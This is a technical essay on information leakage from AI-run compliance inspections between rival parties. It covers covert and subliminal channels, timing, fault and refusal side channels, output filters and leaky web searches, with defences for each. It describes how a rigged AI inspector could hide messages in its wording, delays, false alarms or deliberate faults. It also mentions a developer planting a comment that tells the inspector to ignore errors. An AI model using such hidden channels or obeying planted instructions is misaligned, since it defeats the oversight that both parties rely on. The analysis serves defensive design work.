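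Inspections also allow far fewer questions. With Rowstron's limit of 40 per session, the 2,500 queries of the boundary search would take 63 sessions, or more than a year of weekly inspections. But a low limit may not be enough, as Peng and colleagues' attack shows. B has agreed to the inspector's model and prompt, so it may be able to run the same inspector on its own computers. It could write pairs of compliant codebases that differ only in their use of technique X, try thousands of wordings on them, and pick the question whose answer depends most strongly on X. It would then need to ask A only that one question. The main difficulty for B would be imitating A's code. Peng and colleagues had 25,000 images from the right collection to practise on, and B has nothing comparable unless A's code resembles its own.

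### Answering a reworded question from a stored verdict

One defence is to treat all wordings of a question as the same question. The inspection system would keep a list of past questions and their verdicts. When a new question matched one on the list, the system would repeat the old verdict without reading the files again, and count both as one question. B's 20 wordings would then leak at most 1 bit instead of 4.4. The list would have to include questions from every party, because otherwise several rivals could each ask in different words and share the verdicts.

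The comparison must use only the questions. If it also used A's files, B could check its remaining allowance to see which questions had matched, and learn something about the files from that.

Deciding what counts as the same question is difficult. "Does any reward depend on the reasoning text?" is close to "Does any reward depend on text written before the final answer?" But the second also covers commands that the model writes to run programs, which the agreement allows A to reward, so the true answer could be "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. If the system treats them as one question, B gets a wrong answer, and in another case the mistake could hide a breach. If the system matches questions too strictly, B can reword a question and go back to counting answers. B might also reach a quite different question through a series of small changes, so the system should compare each new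 wording with the original question, not the latest variant.

A stored verdict also preserves mistakes. If the inspector is right 90% of the time, one stored verdict in ten is wrong, and B can no longer discover the error by asking again. The inspector could avoid most of these errors by reading the files several times itself, using wordings that both parties had approved, and releasing only the majority answer. With five independent readings, the majority is right about 99% of the time, and B never sees how the readings split.

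Stored verdicts expire when the files change, and A's training code changes almost every week. B therefore gets a fresh answer to the same question at each inspection and can count false alarms over a year. Majority voting reduces this leak but doesn't eliminate it. In the example with the new grader, 21 independent readings would cut the chance of a false alarm from 30% to about 3% a week. B could still expect one or two false alarms a year after the change, up from practically none before.

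## Fixed answers or written reports

Attacks on one-word answers need many questions or careful preparation because each answer carries so little information. A written report would make B's attack much easier. Each of Rowstron's four permitted answers carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A language model writes a report in tokens, and the models used in *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) pick each token from a vocabulary of 151,665, so each token can carry up to about 17.2 bits. A 300-word report is roughly 400 tokens and can therefore carry up to about 6,900 bits.

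Most of those possible texts are gibberish, and a reader would notice. If the inspector instead writes sensible prose and has two or three equally good options for each token, the report carries about 400 to 630 bits.

| Output | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| "Compliant" or "not compliant" | 1 bit |
| True, false, unsure or error | 2 bits |
| One of 256 findings written in advance | 8 bits |
| A sensible 300-word report | 400 to 630 bits |
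| Any 400 tokens | 6,900 bits |

A 256-bit key would fit into one sensible report. Three reports of arbitrary text could hold the two-kilobyte algorithm from our earlier example, which would take 8,000 of Rowstron's answers to leak.

An honest inspector would use little of this capacity to reveal secrets. A could also read each report before its release and object to anything confidential. But A would not find a message that a dishonest inspector had hidden in the report's wording.

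### Hiding a message in a choice

A *covert channel* carries information through something not meant to carry it, such as the choice between two equally acceptable outputs. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts a famous example from treaty verification. In 1978, the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Soviet sensors would report only whether a missile was present. The Americans would read each message before passing it on, and a digital signature would prove to the Soviets that nobody had forged it.

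Ten bits can identify one silo among 1,000, and if the Soviet Union knew which silos were full, it could target only those. Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, realized that the signatures could carry these bits undetected. He called this a *subliminal channel*.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the simplest version. The sender secretly has two encryption keys, which turn the same message into two different ciphertexts. One public decryption key turns either one back into the message. The Americans decrypt what they receive, find the expected message and pass it on. The Soviets also check which of the two ciphertexts arrived, which gives them one extra bit.

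Some signature schemes leave much more room. In the ElGamal scheme, the signer picks a fresh random number *r* for each signature, so every message has many valid signatures. Here is an example with tiny numbers, in which the public values are the prime 23 and the base 5, and the secret signing key is 3:

1. To sign the message 8, the signer picks *r* = 7 and computes *x* = 5⁷ mod 23 = 17.
2. The signer finds the *y* for which 3*x* + *ry* leaves the same remainder as 8 when divided by 22. This is *y* = 19, so the signature is (17, 19).
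3. Anyone can confirm from public values that the signature is valid.
4. A receiver who knows the signing key can solve the same equation for *r* and gets 7.

If the signer chose 7 deliberately, the receiver has read a hidden message. Ten values of *r* are allowed here, so the signature can hide up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. With numbers of realistic size, the hidden message can be as long as the open one. The parties can close this channel by using a scheme in which every message has exactly one valid signature.

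The United States never adopted the missile plan. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons attributed this to the plan's high cost, not to the flaw he had found. The post includes a request to readers for a second source or an explanation of the attack, so the story's details seem to come largely from Simmons himself.

Language models can similarly hide messages in ordinary prose. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) shows that a sender can convey log₂ *M* bits by choosing among *M* equally valid alternatives, unless a rule fixes which one the sender must use.

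### What an audit can learn from single words

Limiting the answers to a short list removes most of this freedom, but it helps only if the asking party can still inspect properly. Rowstron's audits with *Agentic Witnessing* are the most detailed test of this so far.

The output filter in his prototype is hard-coded, so it still blocks the reply if the asking party tricks the inspector's model into quoting a file. The asking party has its own agent, also a language model, which splits a broad question into narrow true-or-false ones and plans them in rounds. At the end, the agent writes a reasoned verdict for its own side, although it has received only one-word answers.

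These verdicts can be detailed. In the audit of ALPS, a system for scheduling computing jobs, the asking party's agent concluded that the scheduling policies were present but the Linux kernel changes needed to put them into effect were missing. The audit took 52 questions, so the inspector released at most 104 bits. Most of the detail came from the agent, which had read the ALPS paper and knew what to look for.

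Rowstron's agent asked five broad questions about each of the 21 codebases. The first two were whether the code implements the paper and whether there is good evidence that the code produced the paper's results. With the right paper, he expected 42 "yes" answers to these two questions and got 37. He checked the other five and thought the audits were right. One was the ALPS finding, and two concerned StreamBox, whose repository mentions the paper's system but lacks its main parts. When he gave the agent a randomly chosen wrong paper, all 42 answers were "no".

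Auditing code against the wrong paper is an easy test, since a developer that cheats will have code that looks almost compliant. Rowstron found a harder case by accident while auditing his own prototype. His draft described limits on the number of questions before he had programmed them, and the audit reported that they were missing.

The other three questions were whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Rowstron considers the 18 answers that changed between the two runs to be the most borderline cases. He suggests that the asking party's agent could give probabilities instead.

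He also compared the audits with Gemini CLI, a coding tool that had full access to the code and the paper. It agreed with all 42 answers to the first two questions but disputed 11 of the other 63. In three of the 11, it gave the same one-word answer and objected only to the reasons. In others, the audit had reported cryptographic flaws that the tool could not find in the code, an error that would be a false accusation in a treaty inspection.

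StreamBox shows that an inspector can answer many narrow questions reasonably and never mention that the files are empty. The audit judged StreamBox's code complete, but Gemini CLI found that the source files were empty skeletons. Gemini CLI had the paper and all the questions at once, while the inspector started afresh with each question.

The tool can make mistakes, and Rowstron did not check every statement by hand. The tool also belongs to the same family of models as the audit system, so the two may make the same mistakes. I trust the results on the first two questions more than those on the other three because the wrong-paper test independently supports the first two.

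Rowstron also checked his protocol with formal verification software, which proved that the asking party cannot derive the private files from the messages. The proof treats the files as a single secret that someone either has or lacks, so it does not rule out the asking party learning part of them from the answers.

### A false alarm as a signal

A dishonest inspector limited to four permitted words can still leak a secret by choosing among them. The rigged model from the first section, for example, falsely accuses a compliant developer that uses technique X. "Unsure" might be an even better signal, because it accuses nobody and A could hardly prove that the model had really been sure.

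The LessWrong commenter who described the false-alarm scheme proposed a majority vote among five models as a remedy. To see how well it works, suppose A is compliant and each honest model wrongly flags A's code 5% of the time, independently of the others. The rigged models vote "not compliant" if A uses X and "compliant" otherwise.

| Rigged models out of five | Weekly chance of a false alarm if A uses X | If A does not use X | Capacity, bits per verdict |
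|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.05% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.01% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 1 |

A single rigged model can change the verdict only when the other four split evenly, so it has little influence in any one week. But over a year of weekly verdicts, B has about a 52% chance of seeing at least one false alarm if A uses X, compared with 2.5% if A does not. With two rigged models, a false alarm within the year is almost certain if A uses X.

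These figures assume that the honest models make independent mistakes, but models trained on similar data may misjudge the same unusual code. If A's code looks so suspicious that each honest model flags it half the time, four of them will split evenly in 37.5% of cases, and the fifth model then decides the verdict. Majority voting therefore protects A best when its compliance is obvious.

The system must also keep the individual votes secret. Five votes have 32 possible patterns, so they can carry 5 bits if they are visible. A single rigged model could then send its owner one bit every week without changing any verdict.

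Voting also affects the chance of catching a violation. If each model independently detects 70% of violations, a majority vote of five models detects 84%. If each detects only 40%, the majority vote detects 32%. So voting helps with violations that most models detect but makes subtle ones easier to miss, since four weaker models can outvote the one that detects the violation.

### What single words leave out

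If A receives the verdict "not compliant", it cannot tell which code to fix, and B cannot tell whether the violation was accidental or a matter of policy. A also cannot easily appeal if it doesn't know the grounds for the accusation.

Reasons also help people spot mistakes. The audit of the bpftime codebase described it as mainly Python and overlooked its C++ tests. Anyone who knew the project would have seen at once that the audit had gone wrong. Rowstron himself advises people to read the full verdict and not rely on the final word.

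They might also reveal cheating. The filter controls what the inspector sends out, but A could plant a comment in its code that tells the inspector to ignore errors. Rowstron relies mainly on deterrence to prevent this. A has to commit to its files before the inspection, and a signed record shows what the inspector read, so the planted comment leaves evidence. The asking party can check whether the files contain such instructions by asking the inspector, but a model that has already followed them may give the wrong answer.

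Fixed answers also leave out findings that nobody thought to ask about. If an inspector discovered an undeclared training run while checking A's reward code, it could not mention the run in a yes-or-no answer about rewards.

A longer list of fixed answers would solve part of the problem. The parties could write 256 possible findings in advance, such as "breach, apparently accidental, affecting less than 10% of episodes". Choosing one would release at most 8 bits. The list could include "serious finding not listed here", so B would at least learn that something was wrong, but someone would still have to read a report to get the explanation.

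### Reports sealed for the inspected party

Rowstron's inspector does write a full report, the log that only the inspected party, A, can decrypt. It contains the questions, the record of what the inspector read, its reasoning and a short summary of each answer. Both parties receive the encrypted file. A can use it to fix problems or defend itself in court, and B can check against its own copy that A has not substituted a different report.

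But A decides whether to open the report. A has good reason to open it if the inspector has wrongly accused A, but will keep it closed if A has fooled the inspector into saying "compliant". B may treat any refusal as an admission of guilt, which puts pressure on an innocent A to reveal its secrets. The parties could avoid some of these problems by splitting the decryption key among five trustees, so that any three of them could open the report under agreed conditions.

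A cheating developer could also learn from the report which files the inspector opened and what it missed, and prepare better for the next inspection.

Even a sealed report can leak information to B through its length. A rigged model that can choose among 1,024 distinguishable lengths can send B 10 bits per report. The inspection system can prevent this by padding every report to the same size before encrypting it.

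### Charging for each detail

Another option is to let B read a report but limit how much it reveals. Two recent systems do something similar for AI assistants that handle private data, though neither was tested on inspections.

Xie and Li (2026) designed *OCELOT* for assistants that pass a user's details to outside services such as airlines. A small language model marks the sensitive parts of each outgoing message and proposes whether to leave each one unchanged, make it less precise, replace it with a stock phrase, black it out or delete it. Ordinary code then counts a number of bits against a leakage budget for each treatment. Xie and Li set these numbers by testing how much better other language models could guess the secret after seeing the result. If a message would exceed the remaining budget, the code tries a stricter treatment.

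An inspector's report on a breach at A could work the same way. The bits in this example assume that all the possible values are equally likely:

| Detail | In full | Made less precise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes affected | 8.3%, one of 1,000 values (10 bits) | 1% to 10%, one of four ranges (2 bits) |
| Start of the breach | 3 March, one of 365 dates (8.5 bits) | First quarter (2 bits) |
| Cause | One of 256 software components (8 bits) | Accidental, deliberate or unclear (1.6 bits) |
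| Total | 26.5 bits | 5.6 bits |

The less precise version still tells B most of what it needs to judge how serious the breach was. The parties must fix the level of precision in advance, because if the inspector rounded a date only when it coincided with a secret project, B could learn about the project from the rounding.

On 500 simulated tasks, OCELOT leaked an average of 0.31 bits per task and completed 91% of them. CaMeL, a system that either releases a detail in full or withholds it, leaked 0.52 bits and completed 62%. On 200 hand-labelled tasks that were more realistic, OCELOT leaked 0.61 bits and completed 85%.

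OCELOT never exceeded its budget in 22,585 runs, but the budget counts only OCELOT's own estimates of how much each release reveals. When Xie and Li used stronger models as attackers, 7.9% of the releases revealed more than estimated. The estimates were least reliable for details that OCELOT left unchanged or made less precise, which are the details an inspection report would need most. Estimates would also be harder to make for A's secrets, because it is harder to judge how likely a rival considers each possible training method than how common a birthday is.

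Yuan and colleagues count the wording of the answer as part of what leaks. In their setting, a small model on the user's device reads a private document and works with a larger model in the cloud that must not receive it. They first showed that checking the finished answer is not enough. In one common arrangement, the small model sends drafts for the larger one to correct. When they hid a six-digit code in the document, it never appeared in the final answers, but rejected drafts carried the whole code to the cloud in 5 of 48 sessions. An inspector that consults an outside model, as Rowstron's prototype does, could leak secrets in the same way before its answer reaches the filter.

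Their own system, ADLER, sends the cloud only the answer written so far and keeps a ledger of what that answer reveals. For each token it writes, ADLER compares two sets of probabilities: *p*(*w*), the chance that a writer without the private document would choose token *w*, and *q*(*w*), the chance that ADLER chooses it.

Charge = Σ *q*(*w*) ln (*q*(*w*) / *p*(*w*)), summed over all tokens *w*

ADLER measures its budget in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Stock phrases use almost none of it because either writer would use them. Once the budget runs out, ADLER continues as if it had never seen the document. With a budget of 4 nats, an observer who starts with no information has at most a 34% chance of guessing a random six-digit code. With 16 nats, the guarantee no longer protects the code, which contains only 13.8 nats of information.

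Useful explanations turned out to be expensive. Yuan and colleagues tested ADLER on school maths problems after removing the numbers from the cloud model's copy:

| Method | Correct answers | Average charge |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 41% | None |
| ADLER, budget of 16 nats | 2% | 16 nats |
| ADLER, no limit | 83% | 72 nats |
| Cloud model sees everything | 92% | Full disclosure |
| Cloud model writes a program, which the user runs privately | 69% | None |

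A step-by-step solution has to use the private numbers, so a small budget ruins it. Shorter answers needed a smaller budget. On one set of questions about private documents, a budget of 16 nats kept most of the benefit. Inspections could also use the method in the last row: B could write a test without seeing A's data, and the inspector could run it and release only the result.

For an inspection report, the ledger could compare the inspector's wording with what a model that had not read A's files would write. But the inspector would have to release the verdict separately, so that the ledger covers only the explanation. Suppose the ledger included the verdict and the model assigned a 98% probability to "compliant". Stating "not compliant" with certainty would then use ln(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats. With a budget of 2 nats, the inspector could report a violation it had found only about 67% of the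 time, and would have to pass the rest as compliant.

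## Leaks through timing, errors and refusals

Even if the inspector may release only one word, B can also observe when the verdict arrives, whether it arrives at all, and whether the inspector has refused to answer. Each of these can depend on A's secrets.

### What a delay reveals

An AI inspector takes time to open files and reason about them. A language model writes its reasoning one token at a time, so longer reasoning means a longer wait. If A's code is unusual, the inspector may take longer to check it, even if the verdict is still "compliant".

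Delays of this kind can reveal a model's output. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, had language models classify texts and inferred the class from the number of tokens in the response, with precision above 70% on several models, including GPT-4o. An attacker can estimate that number over the network by timing the response.

Suppose an inspection of A's code takes 60 seconds on average if A does not use technique X and 75 seconds if it does, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds either way. If the times follow a bell curve, B can guess whether A uses X from a single delay with 69% accuracy. Averaging ten independent delays raises the accuracy to 94%, even if all ten verdicts are "compliant".

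A rigged inspector can leak more because it can choose its delays. When B can tell 16 delays apart, as in the earlier example, a "one-bit" verdict can carry 5 bits, four of them from the delay. Over a year of weekly verdicts, the inspector could send B 52 × 4 = 208 bits without changing any verdict. If B has a clock precise to the millisecond and the verdict can arrive at any time within a minute, there are 60,000 possible delays, which carry almost 16 bits.

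### Leaks measured in language-model services

Nobody seems to have measured these delays for an AI inspector, but other language-model services provide plenty of evidence. Most chat services send text in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone watching the network could tell which users were asking about the legality of money laundering. They trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic of 28 models. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models, on a scale where guessing gets about 50% and a perfect classifier gets 100%. Most of the information came from packet sizes, and classifiers that used only timing averaged about 70%.

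A one-word verdict gives an eavesdropper much less information, but its length could still reveal the answer. "Not compliant" is four characters longer than "compliant", and common forms of encryption preserve this difference unless the system pads both answers to the same length.

An inspector that consults an outside model, as Rowstron's prototype does, produces far more traffic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded the encrypted messages between teams of AI agents and the model they used. A classifier used packet sizes and timing to identify which of ten kinds of task a team was doing, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts, with up to 90.7% accuracy. The tasks were still detectable from one agent's traffic alone. The conditions favoured the attacker, who had labelled examples of all ten tasks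 and knew where each recording began and ended. The agents also ran on the researchers' own server, without the noise of a real network.

Delays can also leak information between programs that share a machine. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, ran a spying program and a language model on separate graphics processors in one server. Both processors used the same memory controller, so the spying program's memory reads slowed down while the model was writing to memory. Song and colleagues used the length of each slowdown to rank the model's responses by length almost perfectly. They could also tell refusals from answers with up to 95.5% accuracy for models whose refusals are short.

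Two cooperating programs could use the same effect to send 20 bits per second, enough to transfer a 256-bit key in 13 seconds. But the attack on uncooperative models failed in about a third of fresh runs, and a commercial-style setup that wrote to memory in short bursts leaked nothing measurable. Putting the two programs on separate memory controllers almost eliminated the signal. Running the inspector alone on its own machine avoids the problem.

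Reusing earlier computation can also leak secrets. Many services store the computation for a prompt's opening and answer faster when another prompt begins with the same words. An attacker can guess how a stranger's prompt continues, send the guess, and watch for a fast response. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran this attack on a 14-billion-parameter model and identified the next token from 467 candidates in 92.4% of cases.

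The stored verdicts from our earlier defence against reworded questions have the same weakness. If the system answers a repeated question in a fraction of a second and a new one in 45 seconds, B can find out which questions A's other rivals have already asked. Yan and Zhang tested a similar system, which stored answers on 40 medical topics and reused them for similarly worded questions. Their attacker was right 99.2% of the time about whether someone had already asked about a given topic, compared with 50% for guessing. When Yan and Zhang delayed the stored answers to match new ones, the attacker's accuracy fell to between 47% and 54%.

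### Equal delays, batches and random delays

Defences for chat services either work only partly or slow the service down. In the table, the results on chat topics come from McDonald and Bar Or's tests on GPT-4o mini, and the results on hidden words come from Yan and Zhang.

| Defence | What the attacker wants | Attacker's score, before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send five tokens at a time | Topic of a chat | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text arrives in chunks |
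| Insert fake packets | Topic of a chat | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
| Pad tokens to random lengths | Topic of a chat | 97.5% → 92.9% | Longer messages |
| Store earlier work separately for each user | Hidden word in a prompt | 92.4% → 0.5% | Response starts 44% to 46% later |
| Delay all sensitive responses equally | Hidden word in a prompt | 33.4% → about 0% | Response starts after 417 milliseconds, not 149 |

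These defences worked unusually poorly for GPT-4o mini. For most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tested, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk. But grouping still leaks some information. *NetEcho* (2025) points out that the groups arrive at regular intervals and that their sizes give clues about the tokens inside. Sending all traffic at a constant rate hides more, but it adds delay and uses more bandwidth. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) reports that Tamaraw, a strong defence of this kind, increased delays on the anonymity network Tor by 78% and bandwidth use by 135%.

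An inspector can tolerate delays that would make a chat service unusable. Under the agreement between A and B, the system could finish its work on Wednesday and release every verdict at noon on Friday. B would receive the verdicts two days later and would learn nothing from their timing.

Equal delays add up when B asks follow-up questions. Forty questions take half an hour at 45 seconds each, but six hours and 40 minutes if every answer has to wait for a ten-minute deadline. Batching avoids most of this delay. If B submits its questions in four rounds of ten, and the inspector works on all ten at once and releases the answers together, the session takes 40 minutes, but B can adapt its questions only between rounds.

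The deadline must be long enough for almost every inspection, because B can also observe a missed deadline. Yan and Zhang set theirs so that about 97% of ordinary slow responses would meet it. They estimated that each attempt still leaked up to 0.06 bits.

Random delays are easier to add but give weaker protection, since B can average them out. If the system in the technique X example adds a random delay with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, B needs about 170 verdicts, instead of ten, to be right 94% of the time. Collecting them would take more than three years at one verdict a week, but only five sessions at 40 questions per session. The random delay must come from a device outside the inspector, because a rigged inspector could produce delays that look random but carry a message.

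### A deliberate fault as a message

Errors leak information if they depend on what the inspector reads. If the inspector crashes on very large files, for example, an error suggests that A has one. Separate messages for "file too large", "out of time" and "unreadable format" would reveal more, as they did in Bleichenbacher's attack. The system should give B the same reply for every kind of failure and send the details only to A.

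A rigged computer can also cause errors on purpose. Cankaya's design for rival states releases a result only if at least three computers agree on it. The inspected state, the asking state and a third party each trust a different one. Each computer repeats the recorded AI work and checks it against the agreed rules.

This process can stop early in several ways. If the inspected state cannot produce a record, or the record does not match the digital fingerprint taken earlier, the state has failed the check. If repeating the work gives a different result, the state may have lied about the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers' results differ from each other, nothing leaves the facility and the two states investigate.

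The asking state's computer can use the last of these rules to leak one bit by giving a wrong result if the answer to its owner's question is "yes".

Cankaya traces this idea to research on smart cards. Attackers had learned to extract secret keys by disturbing a card's calculations and studying the wrong results, so experts recommended that cards check each result before releasing it. *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) showed that attackers could still learn key bits from whether the card gave a correct answer.

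Suppose a card uses a stored number only if the next bit of its key is 1, and an attacker corrupts that number. If the card still gives the correct answer, the bit is 0. If it detects an error and gives no answer, the bit is 1. Here an outsider disturbs an honest card, whereas in Cankaya's case the dishonest computer causes its own fault.

Releasing the majority's result would stop a single rigged computer from blocking a verdict. But the asking state would have to accept a "compliant" verdict that its own computer had rejected, and it might suspect collusion behind the other two results.

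Cankaya instead relies on the agreed budget for such faults, counting each deliberate one as one bit. That count is too low if the computer can choose when to fail, because the timing of the fault also carries information. With *T* verdicts and at most *f* faults, the number of possible patterns is

*N* = C(*T*, 0) + C(*T*, 1) + … + C(*T*, *f*)

where C(*T*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* verdicts out of *T*. The faults can carry up to log₂ *N* bits. If A and B allow two faults in 52 weekly verdicts, there are 1 + 52 + 1,326 = 1,379 patterns, so the limit is about 10.4 bits a year, not 2. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of AI workloads a day. If it released a million results separately, a single well-timed fault could carry about 20 bits.

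Batching helps here too. If the system released A's verdicts once a month and withheld the whole batch after any disagreement, two faults in 12 batches could carry only 6.3 bits. But B might then hear about a breach a month late.

The budget must also allow for accidental disagreements. If the computers disagree by accident in 1% of weeks, a budget of zero would trigger an investigation in 41% of years, even if everyone is honest. A budget of two would do so in only 1.5% of years. Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if the parties treat every bug as a violation, and that cheats would take advantage if the parties dismissed every anomaly as a malfunction. The states would therefore need to test the system first to learn which faults occur naturally.

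### Cleaning the output link

A verdict that all the computers have approved can still carry a hidden message if the asking state's equipment sends it. The transmitter could vary the brightness or wavelength of its light, or send the verdict a fraction of a second early. Cankaya's remedy has three steps:

1. The inspected state's own equipment receives the light signal, converts it into an electrical one and then sends it on as new light. Only the digital message survives the conversion.
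2. The same equipment sends the message at a fixed time with others in a batch, or after a random delay.
3. A passive glass splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the asking state's equipment, which checks that the inspected state has not changed the message.

Both states can examine the splitter under a microscope, because it is just fused glass fibre with no electronics to hide anything in.

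In Cankaya's design, the devices that record network traffic do not send timestamps, because a rigged device could hide a message in the last digits and nobody could prove that the digits were wrong. Each state records the arrival time itself instead.

### Refusals that answer the question

Suppose A tells the inspector to refuse any question whose answer would reveal a trade secret. B asks whether A uses technique X. If A does not, there is no secret to protect and the inspector answers "no". If A does, the inspector refuses, and B knows that the answer is "yes".

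Researchers who study statistical databases have worked on this problem for decades. *Query Auditing*, a lecture by Shmatikov, gives an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim, which we can adapt to our case. A has spent a secret amount on each of three training runs. The inspector may answer questions about the three runs as a group but must refuse if an answer would let B work out the cost of any single run.

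B asks for the total, and the inspector answers $15 million. B then asks for the cost of the most expensive run. If that run cost more than $5 million, the inspector could safely answer, because B would not know which run it was. The answer would reveal any individual run's cost only if all three cost exactly $5 million, so if the inspector refuses, B knows that each one did.

A refusal can also leak secrets once a later query is answered. In another of Nissim's examples, the secrets are three numbers between 0 and 100, and the inspector must not let B learn any of them to within 1. B asks for the sum of the first two numbers, and the inspector refuses. B concludes that both are at most 1 or both are at least 99, because any other sum would have left each number uncertain by more than 1. B then asks for the sum of the second and third numbers, and the inspector answers 50. The second number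 therefore cannot be 99 or more, so the first two are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50. The inspector failed to account for what its refusal had revealed.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed that the inspector use only the new question and the earlier questions and answers to decide whether to refuse. B has this information too and could work out the decision itself, so it learns nothing new about the data from a refusal.

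In the example with the three runs, the inspector checks whether any costs that add up to $15 million would make the answer revealing. Three equal costs would, so it refuses whatever the real costs are:

| Real costs, in $ millions | Inspector that looks at the data before refusing | Simulatable inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | Refuses, which reveals all three | Refuses |
| 1, 4, 10 | Answers 10 | Refuses |

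However, the simulatable inspector refuses many harmless questions. For yes-or-no secrets, this strict rule would forbid every count. If B asks how many of 12 runs used technique X, the answer could be 12, which would reveal that every run used it.

Under a looser rule, the inspector could refuse only if a revealing answer is likely enough. If B thinks each run is equally likely to have used X or not, a count over 12 runs reveals whether every run used X only when it is 0 or 12, which happens one time in 2,048. A count over two runs does so half the time. An inspector with a limit of one in 1,000 would answer the question about 12 runs and refuse the one about two. The inspector would still decide without looking at the data, but A would have to estimate what B already believes.

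*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) describes a different approach, in which the system works out what each refusal has revealed and accounts for this when considering later questions.

For an AI inspector, the simplest way to follow Kenthapadi and colleagues' rule is to have a separate model decide whether to refuse. That model would see only B's questions and the answers so far, not A's files, so it could not recognize when an innocent-looking question touches on something unusual in A's code. The inspector would have to answer such a question anyway, because refusing it after reading the code would reveal that something was there. The same rule should apply to answering "unsure", since an inspector that does so to avoid sensitive answers is effectively refusing.

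### Filters that confirm a guess

An output filter can leak in the same way as a refusal. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues studied filters that stop a language model from repeating its training data word for word. The filters were meant to protect privacy, but each blocked output confirmed that the text was in the training data.

An attacker who knows how a secret begins can therefore get the model to write possible continuations and see which ones the filter blocks. Debenedetti and colleagues extracted private cryptographic keys from a public model's training data this way. The attack works even if the model has not memorized the keys, because the filter checks the output against the training data. They also used the filter on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to find the exact date its training data ended.

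Query filters can leak information too. Some services reject queries that resemble earlier ones to stop attackers from spreading an attack over many accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker can use these rejections to learn what other users have asked.

An inspection system would have the same problem if A could strike confidential details out of a written report before B read it. Suppose B asks the inspector to compare A's reward method with five published ones. If A strikes out the paragraph on the third method, B can guess which one A uses. The parties could avoid this by deciding before the inspection which kinds of detail to remove from every report, regardless of the inspector's findings.

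The filter in Rowstron's prototype is safer because it checks only whether the reply is one of the four permitted words and does not compare it with A's files. B should still not be able to see that the filter has blocked a reply. A rigged inspector could trigger the filter on purpose, and the block would act as a fifth answer, raising the limit from 2 bits to log₂ 5, or about 2.3. If the filter replaces every forbidden reply with "error", the limit stays at 2 bits.

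## What the questions themselves reveal

Questions can leak secrets, just as answers can. An inspector that searches the internet while reading A's files may reveal their contents in its search terms. B's questions may also show A what B already knows and who told B.

### Searching the web while reading secrets

Suppose the inspector finds an unfamiliar reward method in A's code and searches for "language model grades its own tool calls reward". Whoever runs the search engine then has a good idea of how A trains its models. That could be a competitor such as Google, which also develops AI. The output filter doesn't catch this leak because it checks only the verdict. A rigged inspector could also leak secrets through searches on purpose, since a search of ten words, each from a list of 1,024, can carry 100 bits.

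Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), from the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, point out that AI agents may expose sensitive information even if nobody attacks them. Several searches that each look harmless can together reveal a fact. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 1,001 chains of research questions. Most chains mix questions about a company's synthetic internal documents with questions about public web pages, and each question depends on an earlier answer. A language model acting as an observer sees all of the agent's web searches in order, but not the documents, the agent's reasoning or its final answer.

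In one example, the agent searches the web twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a company called Lee's Market. It then finds the figure, 15%, in an internal document and uses it in a web search on another subject. The observer can guess that 15% was the answer to the first two searches.

Across six models, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 10% to 43% of chains. Gurung and colleagues then tried to reduce the leakage of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

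| Version of the model | Chains solved | Chains that leaked a private fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| With a prompt warning about leaks | 44.5% | 25.5% |
| With names from the internal documents removed from searches | 48.8% | 11.6% |
| Trained only to solve the chains | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve them and avoid leaks | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| The same, with all recognized names removed from searches | 52.6% | 1.1% |

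Training only for success increased leakage, partly because the model searched more. The training against leaks used a second model to estimate whether a batch of searches would reveal anything, alone or combined with earlier ones. The warning prompt cut leakage from 9.7% to 1.9% for Gemma4-31B-IT but made no difference for StepFun-3.5-Flash.

These figures are better suited to comparing defences than to predicting leakage in practice, because the chains were designed to provoke leaks and the observer saw every search. The defences would also work less well in an inspection. The trained model protected the company partly by naming it less often, in 17% of searches instead of 43%, but someone watching an inspection of A already knows whose files the inspector is reading. The subject of the research was much harder to hide than the facts. When Gurung and colleagues used a stronger observer,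 Claude Opus 4.7, it identified what the agent was researching in 96% of chains before the training and 76% afterwards. If the subject is A's unpublished reward method, revealing the subject alone is a serious leak.

Encrypting the searches would not solve the problem. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) looked only at which websites an agent visited and when. The agent visited between 70 and 140 sites in a typical task, and by their measure, the attack recovered over 73% of what the user's request was about from those visits.

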